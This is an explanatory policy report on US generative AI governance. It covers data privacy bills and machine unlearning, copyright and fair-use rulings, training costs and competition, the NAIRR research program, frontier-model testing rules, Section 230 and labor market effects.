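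The SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413), a Republican bill, would replace this patchwork with one national standard. Its latest known step is a House subcommittee hearing on June 3, 2026, covered in Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). A witness from the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said that small businesses struggle with differing state rules. Opponents answered that the bill was weak and favored companies over consumers, as summarized in Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*. The bill's effect depends largely on whether states could keep stronger rules. Two days after the hearing, the Massachusetts House voted 146–0 for a bill that requires consent before a company sells sensitive data and lets individuals sue in some cases, according to WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026). A weaker federal law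 that overrode state laws would make such a bill pointless.

Greene-Sanders also lists a Senate bill, the Consumer Data Privacy and Security Act (S. 4211), which has had no known action since its introduction. Both bills expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

Even a comprehensive privacy law might not cover scraping. Busch points out that some state laws exempt public data, and that California's law, the broadest, excludes most of it. Supporters present the SECURE Data Act as an extension of the state laws, so it could easily exempt public data too.

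Consent has a similar problem, because a developer that copies billions of pages has no contact with the people described on them. Consent could work better for chats, but few users will read the six or more documents that govern ChatGPT. Greene-Sanders suggests requiring "implicit or explicit consent," and explains that using the app counts as implicit consent. A law that accepted implicit consent would change nothing. Requiring users to opt in is feasible, since companies already leave business customers' data out of training unless the customer agrees, but companies would lose training data.

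### Can deletion reach a trained model?

A company can delete a chat from its database, but not from a model trained on it in the same way, because training spreads the effect of each passage over billions of parameters that also encode everything else. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 could reproduce pages that had since disappeared from the web.

Retraining a model without the personal data removes it, but requires repeating the whole training run. Researchers are trying to edit trained models instead, as in *Private Memorization Editing* (2025). Developers can also train a model to refuse to repeat personal data, as Anthropic says it does, but the data may still be in the parameters.

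Checking the result is just as hard. Suppose a company edits its model and tells a regulator that a woman's address is gone. The regulator can prove the company wrong by getting the model to produce the address, but a failed attempt proves very little because, as Cooper and colleagues explain, a model can memorize text that a given test doesn't bring out. Their tests on books detected memorization even where the model had only about a 10⁻²⁷ chance of producing the passage. Nobody will ever see a model produce such a passage, so a law might reasonably require only that no one can extract the data with realistic effort, which evaluators can at least test.

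The only sure way to remove personal data from a trained model is to delete the model. King and colleagues note that the FTC has ordered three companies to delete both personal data and the algorithms they had built with it, though none of them was a large developer of language models. Limits that apply before training are far easier to enforce, which is a reason to prefer the data minimization part of Busch's option to the deletion part.

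Busch also suggests giving agencies new powers or more resources. In September 2025 the FTC asked seven companies how they test companion chatbots, limit minors' use and comply with privacy rules. Writing eleven months later, Greene-Sanders describes the questions but reports no findings.

### Scraping and contracts

Busch writes that no federal law bans scraping public data, and that some courts have found that the main anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, doesn't apply to public websites. The leading case is *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, about a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles. She doesn't mention that in November 2022, six months before the primer came out, the trial court ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, or that hiQ then accepted a $500,000 judgment.

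Contract claims have had mixed success since. In January 2024 a federal judge rejected Meta's claim against the data company Bright Data because Meta's terms didn't forbid collecting public pages while logged out. In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that it had breached Reddit's terms by scraping users' posts to train Claude. Such cases protect platforms rather than the people who wrote the posts. Reddit licenses its users' posts to Google, so a win might only mean that developers have to pay Reddit.

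Busch's objection to a general limit on scraping is good, since journalists and researchers use the same methods. Congress could avoid most of the problem by regulating what companies do with personal data after collecting it.

### Privacy technology

The privacy primer's last option, research on privacy-enhancing technologies, has produced the most encouraging result. One of these technologies is differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can affect the finished model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one example. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

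Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε and δ are small, the result is almost equally likely with or without the example, so the model can't depend much on it. Google trained a language model this way and tested it on about a million passages from its training data. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that the test detected no memorization in this model but some in every ordinary model in the same family.

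Differential privacy's guarantee applies to each training example rather than each person, so it is weaker for someone whose phone number appears on a thousand pages. Carlini and colleagues note that differential privacy also slows training and usually makes models less accurate, because they fail to learn what is rare in the data. Busch raises a similar concern about small datasets, which may represent some groups poorly.

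## What else did the primers ask Congress to consider, and what has been decided?

CRS covered privacy in a separate report. The generative AI overview covers most of the other policy questions in about half a page, sorted into five groups, and Harris's April 2025 text keeps all five.

| Group | Main question in June 2023 | Added by April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and ethics | Should Congress restrict generative AI in high-risk uses, such as mental health therapy? | Would more guidance for particular sectors help? |
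| Testing and transparency | Should Congress support or require independent testing? | Do companies test their own models well enough? |
| Economy and workforce | What should the government do to retrain workers? | Should a scholarship program bring AI experts into government? |
| Research and competition | How can Congress widen access to data and computing power? | Should it do more to support US leadership, given open models like DeepSeek's? |
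| Oversight and regulation | Do agencies have the powers and resources they need? | Nothing substantial |

Congress has answered very few of these questions by law. As of August 3, 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of selected AI bills, showed only the TAKE IT DOWN Act as enacted. That law makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. On the first group of questions, the KIDS Act had advanced furthest of the bills in the tracker, passing the House in June 2026. It would make chatbot providers tell minors that a chatbot isn't a person and that its advice doesn't come from a licensed professional, which is much weaker than restricting AI therapy.

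Copyright isn't in any of the five groups because CRS covers it in Zirpoli's Legal Sidebar. More has been happening on copyright than on any of those groups, nearly all of it in court.

### Can anyone own what a model produces?

US copyright law requires a human author. Stephen Thaler challenged this rule in court in June 2022, after the Copyright Office refused to register an image that he said an AI program had made "autonomously." He lost in the trial court, then in the federal appeals court in Washington in March 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

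The appeals court based its decision on the wording of the Copyright Act, which mentions authors' lifespans, family members and signatures. Zirpoli notes that the court didn't decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author. If only the Act requires one, Congress could change the rule with an ordinary bill.

Thaler's case was unusually simple because he claimed no creative role. Most people who use an image generator write prompts, and the Copyright Office holds that prompts alone don't make someone an author. It compares the user to a client who gives an artist general directions. Some applicants compare the program to a camera instead, since the Supreme Court accepted in 1884 that a photographer can be an author. The Office's comparison seems better for a short prompt, which can produce a different picture each time, but less convincing when someone revises an image through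 hundreds of prompts. A pending case, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, may settle the point.

Works that combine human and AI material are easier to judge. For the graphic novel *Zarya of the Dawn*, the Copyright Office decided that copyright could cover the text and the arrangement of the images, but not the AI-generated images. By January 2025 it had registered hundreds of works that include AI material, protecting only the human contribution in each. The Office sees no need for new legislation on this, because each work needs its own analysis.

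### Is training fair use?

Developers copy works in order to train on them, often without permission. Copyright owners have filed more than 150 lawsuits over this, according to a survey Zirpoli cites. The companies' main defense is fair use, which depends on four factors:

1. the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative," meaning that it serves a new purpose
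2. the nature of the copied work
3. how much of the work the defendant copied
4. the effect on the market for the work, which the Supreme Court has called the most important factor

In June 2025, two judges on the same federal court in California applied these factors to language models. Authors had sued Anthropic over Claude (*Bartz*) and Meta over Llama (*Kadrey*).

| Issue | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Kadrey v. Meta* |
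|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Favors Anthropic | Favors Meta |
| Nature of the work | Favors the authors | Favors the authors |
| Amount copied | Favors Anthropic | Favors Meta |
| Market effect | Favors Anthropic | Authors lacked evidence |
| Training on the books | Fair | Fair |
| Downloading pirated books | Not fair | Fair |

Meta and Anthropic had both downloaded books from pirate sites. The *Kadrey* judge treated Meta's downloads as part of the training and found them fair use because the training was fair use. The *Bartz* judge considered Anthropic's downloads separately from the training. Anthropic had kept the pirated books in a "central library," used only parts of it for training, and could have used the rest for anything. The judge ruled that this was infringement, but that buying printed books and scanning them was fair use.

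The judges also disagreed about market dilution. Suppose a developer trains a model on a gardening guide, and people use the model to write a thousand competing guides that copy nothing from it, so the author sells fewer books. The *Bartz* judge thought this harm doesn't count, because copyright doesn't protect authors from competition by works that don't infringe. The *Kadrey* judge thought it could count, perhaps "decisively," and said the plaintiffs might have had a winning argument but failed to prove it. The Copyright Office also thinks dilution can count, while some scholars reject the idea. This is the most important open question in these cases, since future plaintiffs will bring sales figures.

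A judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but the company still agreed to pay $1.5 billion to copyright owners and their lawyers over books it got from pirates. The court approved the settlement in July 2026. The settlement mostly shows how expensive it can be to get books from pirates, and is little guide to the price of training on them.

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit issued the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. ROSS Intelligence had used summaries of points of law from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database, to train a tool that answered questions with passages from court opinions. The court held that this was not fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the case "no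 more than an ordinary copyright case" in which a company copied material to compete directly with the material's owner.

Zirpoli thinks the ruling may matter little for generative AI, because the court noted that ROSS's tool didn't create any new expression. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, disagrees in an article by its own Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Both have a point, since a chatbot that draws on Westlaw's summaries and competes with Westlaw would closely resemble ROSS's tool, but a general-purpose chatbot that learned from millions of books would not. The decision binds only the federal courts of a few eastern states. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which nobody can own the wording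 of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways.

Output can also infringe copyright if it is substantially similar to a work the developer copied. Disney and Universal are suing the image generator Midjourney over characters from *Star Wars*, *Frozen* and other films. Copying an artist's general style is usually legal, but the CREATOR Act, which Steptoe lists as introduced, would give visual artists a right to control commercial imitations of their style.

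So far Congress has followed the wait-and-see option, though other approaches have been proposed. The COPIED Media Act, the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act and a draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would make developers liable for training on some or all copyrighted material. The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners use subpoenas to find out whether a developer had used their work, and the CLEAR Act would make developers tell the Copyright Office which copyrighted works they had used. These last two would be useful however the courts rule on fair use, because an author who doesn't know about the copying can't sue or ask for a license.

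The White House also said in March 2026 that the courts should decide, but in September the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI.

If training is not fair use, developers will need licenses for a huge number of works. The Copyright Office considers voluntary licensing feasible in some cases and recommends leaving that market alone for now. It has reservations about compulsory licenses and about requiring copyright owners to opt out if they don't want developers to use their work.

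### What does training cost, and who can afford it?

Harris's question about competition depends on how expensive models are. In June 2023, she put the training cost of GPT-3 at over $4.6 million. In April 2025, she gave a range of "millions to tens of millions of dollars" for large models, and in her July 2025 paper on DeepSeek, she cited an estimate of about $79 million for GPT-4. In November 2026, Cho and colleagues reported an estimate of around $390 million for Grok 4, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that xAI released in July 2025.

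That is about 85 times the GPT-3 figure, for a model released five years later. The true ratio could be quite different, since the estimates may use different methods. The Grok 4 estimate includes hardware wear and electricity but not staff or data. Still, the overview's "tens of millions" is now much too low for the most expensive models.

DeepSeek seems to be the great exception. It reported training its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia chips in 2.8 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip working for an hour), at a cost of less than $5.6 million. The figures are consistent:

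2,800,000 GPU hours ÷ 2,048 chips ≈ 1,367 hours ≈ 57 days

2,800,000 GPU hours × $2 per hour = $5,600,000

Two dollars an hour is the price of renting the chips, so the total leaves out the cost of buying them, which Harris says would be tens of millions of dollars. The total also covers only one training run and excludes staff, data and earlier experiments.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million can be compared with the estimate for Grok 4, although some analysts conclude that nobody should compare it with American figures. Both figures charge the model only for its share of the hardware's life, and both omit staff and data. Adding the full price of the chips to DeepSeek's side alone would make the comparison worse. But the comparison can't show that DeepSeek was 70 times as efficient, because Grok 4 is a later and larger model. It also doesn't show that a start-up could do the same for $5.6 million,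 since the start-up would also have to pay for experiments and staff.

Cho and colleagues give evidence both that the market is competitive and that it isn't. Several companies are investing heavily in foundation models, and some tools let customers switch between rival models, although switching can take weeks. But Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft own much of the infrastructure, develop their own models, and have invested billions in companies with competing models. In July 2024, American, British and European competition authorities warned that a few firms might control the chips, computing power and expertise, extend their existing dominance into AI, or use partnerships to steer the market.

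The Justice Department has looked into whether Nvidia penalized customers who also bought other chips, and the FTC has examined Microsoft's cloud licenses and its partnership with OpenAI. By November 13, 2026, neither agency had sued anyone for anticompetitive conduct in generative AI. This is weak evidence that the market is healthy, because antitrust investigations take years and large firms can dominate a market without breaking the law.

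### A permanent research resource

Both versions of the overview suggest that Congress could give researchers access to computing power by writing the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) into law. The National Science Foundation (NSF) started NAIRR as a two-year pilot in January 2024. The program offers researchers and educators computing time, data, models and training. At least 14 federal agencies and 26 private partners were contributing by November 2026, and in September NSF set up an operations center to make the program long-term. A House bill, H.R. 2385, would write NAIRR into law.

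Supporters say NAIRR would help researchers and start-ups that can't afford computing power. Cho and colleagues add that academic research led to more than 14,000 start-ups between 1996 and 2017. They object that NAIRR's private partners include the big providers it is supposed to make researchers less dependent on. A researcher who builds everything on one company's cloud may find it hard to leave. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring systems that work together.

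The program's size matters more. One training run at Grok 4's estimated cost would take about 4% of NSF's 2025 budget of $9.06 billion. NAIRR could pay for a lot of good research and many small models, but it is very unlikely to produce a competitor to xAI or Google. Congress could reasonably make it permanent to support science, without expecting it to do much to reduce concentration at the top of the market.

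### Does anyone have to test these models?

In 2023 Harris asked whether Congress should require independent testing, but no federal law requires it. Her 2025 CRS report, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, counts hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, fewer than 30 of which had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those were provisions in spending or defense bills, and none set up broad powers to regulate AI.

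Presidents have acted instead, through orders that the next president can undo. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including how they had trained and tested them. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

Trump's order on advanced models, Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, relies on developers' cooperation. CRS's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that agencies use classified tests of a model's hacking abilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model." If it is, the developer may let the government examine it for 30 days before giving other trusted partners access, but can decline. The order left agencies to define a covered model by August 1 and provided no new money.

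CRS notes that the review will have gaps if major developers don't take part, if the definition is too narrow or if 30 days is too short. Nonparticipation is the most serious of these, because a company with something to hide has the most reason to opt out. The order also focuses mainly on cybersecurity, so a model could pass without anyone checking whether it gives dangerous medical advice.

The administration considered licensing the most powerful models before it chose this lighter approach, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, recommended a licensing agency and independent audits to the Senate in May 2023. Critics feared that licenses would keep out start-ups and open-source developers. Besides seeking cooperation, the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model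 with advanced hacking abilities, according to CRS. A developer could fairly complain that rules written in advance would be more predictable.

Three states have gone further than Congress. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares their laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the audits.

| Law | In effect | Main duties of large developers | Independent check |
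|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | None |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | With revenue over $500 million: publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to New York's | Annual audits from 2028 |

New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is small for a company with $500 million in revenue. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, so its law comes closest to what Harris asked about. But an auditor could confirm that a company followed its own safety framework without running any tests on the model.

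These state laws may not last. In December 2025, Trump signed an order threatening states with lawsuits and the loss of some federal funds over their AI laws, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2025). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, says no president or agency can erase a state law (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)). It is right about presidents, but an agency can sometimes override state law, though only with authority from Congress. Congress has given no agency broad authority over AI.

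Congress could override the states' laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would freeze state laws on AI development but also require audits of the leading developers twice a year (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). If passed in 2027, it could block the first Illinois audits and replace them with more frequent federal ones. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

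Harris's other oversight question, whether agencies already have enough power, still has no good answer. The White House budget office told agencies to list their powers over AI, but few seem to have published a full reply. Existing law does cover some uses of AI. For example, the FTC accused the drugstore chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition unfairly, and the company agreed to a five-year ban on using it. But the FTC acted only after the alleged harm, which is a poor model for dangers that testing could find before release.

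### Liability and jobs

Section 230, a 1996 law, protects online services from liability for what other people post. CRS's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) discusses whether it also covers what a chatbot writes. Many courts deny protection to a company that "materially contributed" to the illegal content. A chatbot composes its own sentences, which suggests that Section 230 doesn't apply, but it also draws on other people's text and responds to a user's prompt, much as a search engine does. The argument against protection is stronger, especially when the model produces a false claim that appears nowhere in its training data. Courts have mostly avoided the question. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) describes a suit against Character.AI that survived an early challenge as a case about unsafe design, and a defamation suit that OpenAI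 won partly because ChatGPT warns users about errors. A 2023 Senate bill, S. 1993, would have removed any Section 230 protection for generative AI.

CRS's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026) distinguishes between tasks that AI takes over and tasks in which it makes workers more productive, though the same tool can do both. In one study, suggestions from an AI tool improved the skills of inexperienced customer-support agents, and the improvement continued when the tool was temporarily unavailable. But AI also does well at the routine work that employers give to beginners, so firms might hire fewer of them and later run short of experienced staff. A Brookings review found the evidence on current effects inconclusive, and CRS (2026) warns that employers can't or won't report everything about how AI is changing their workforce. Congress would need better data to know which workers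 to retrain, and for what.
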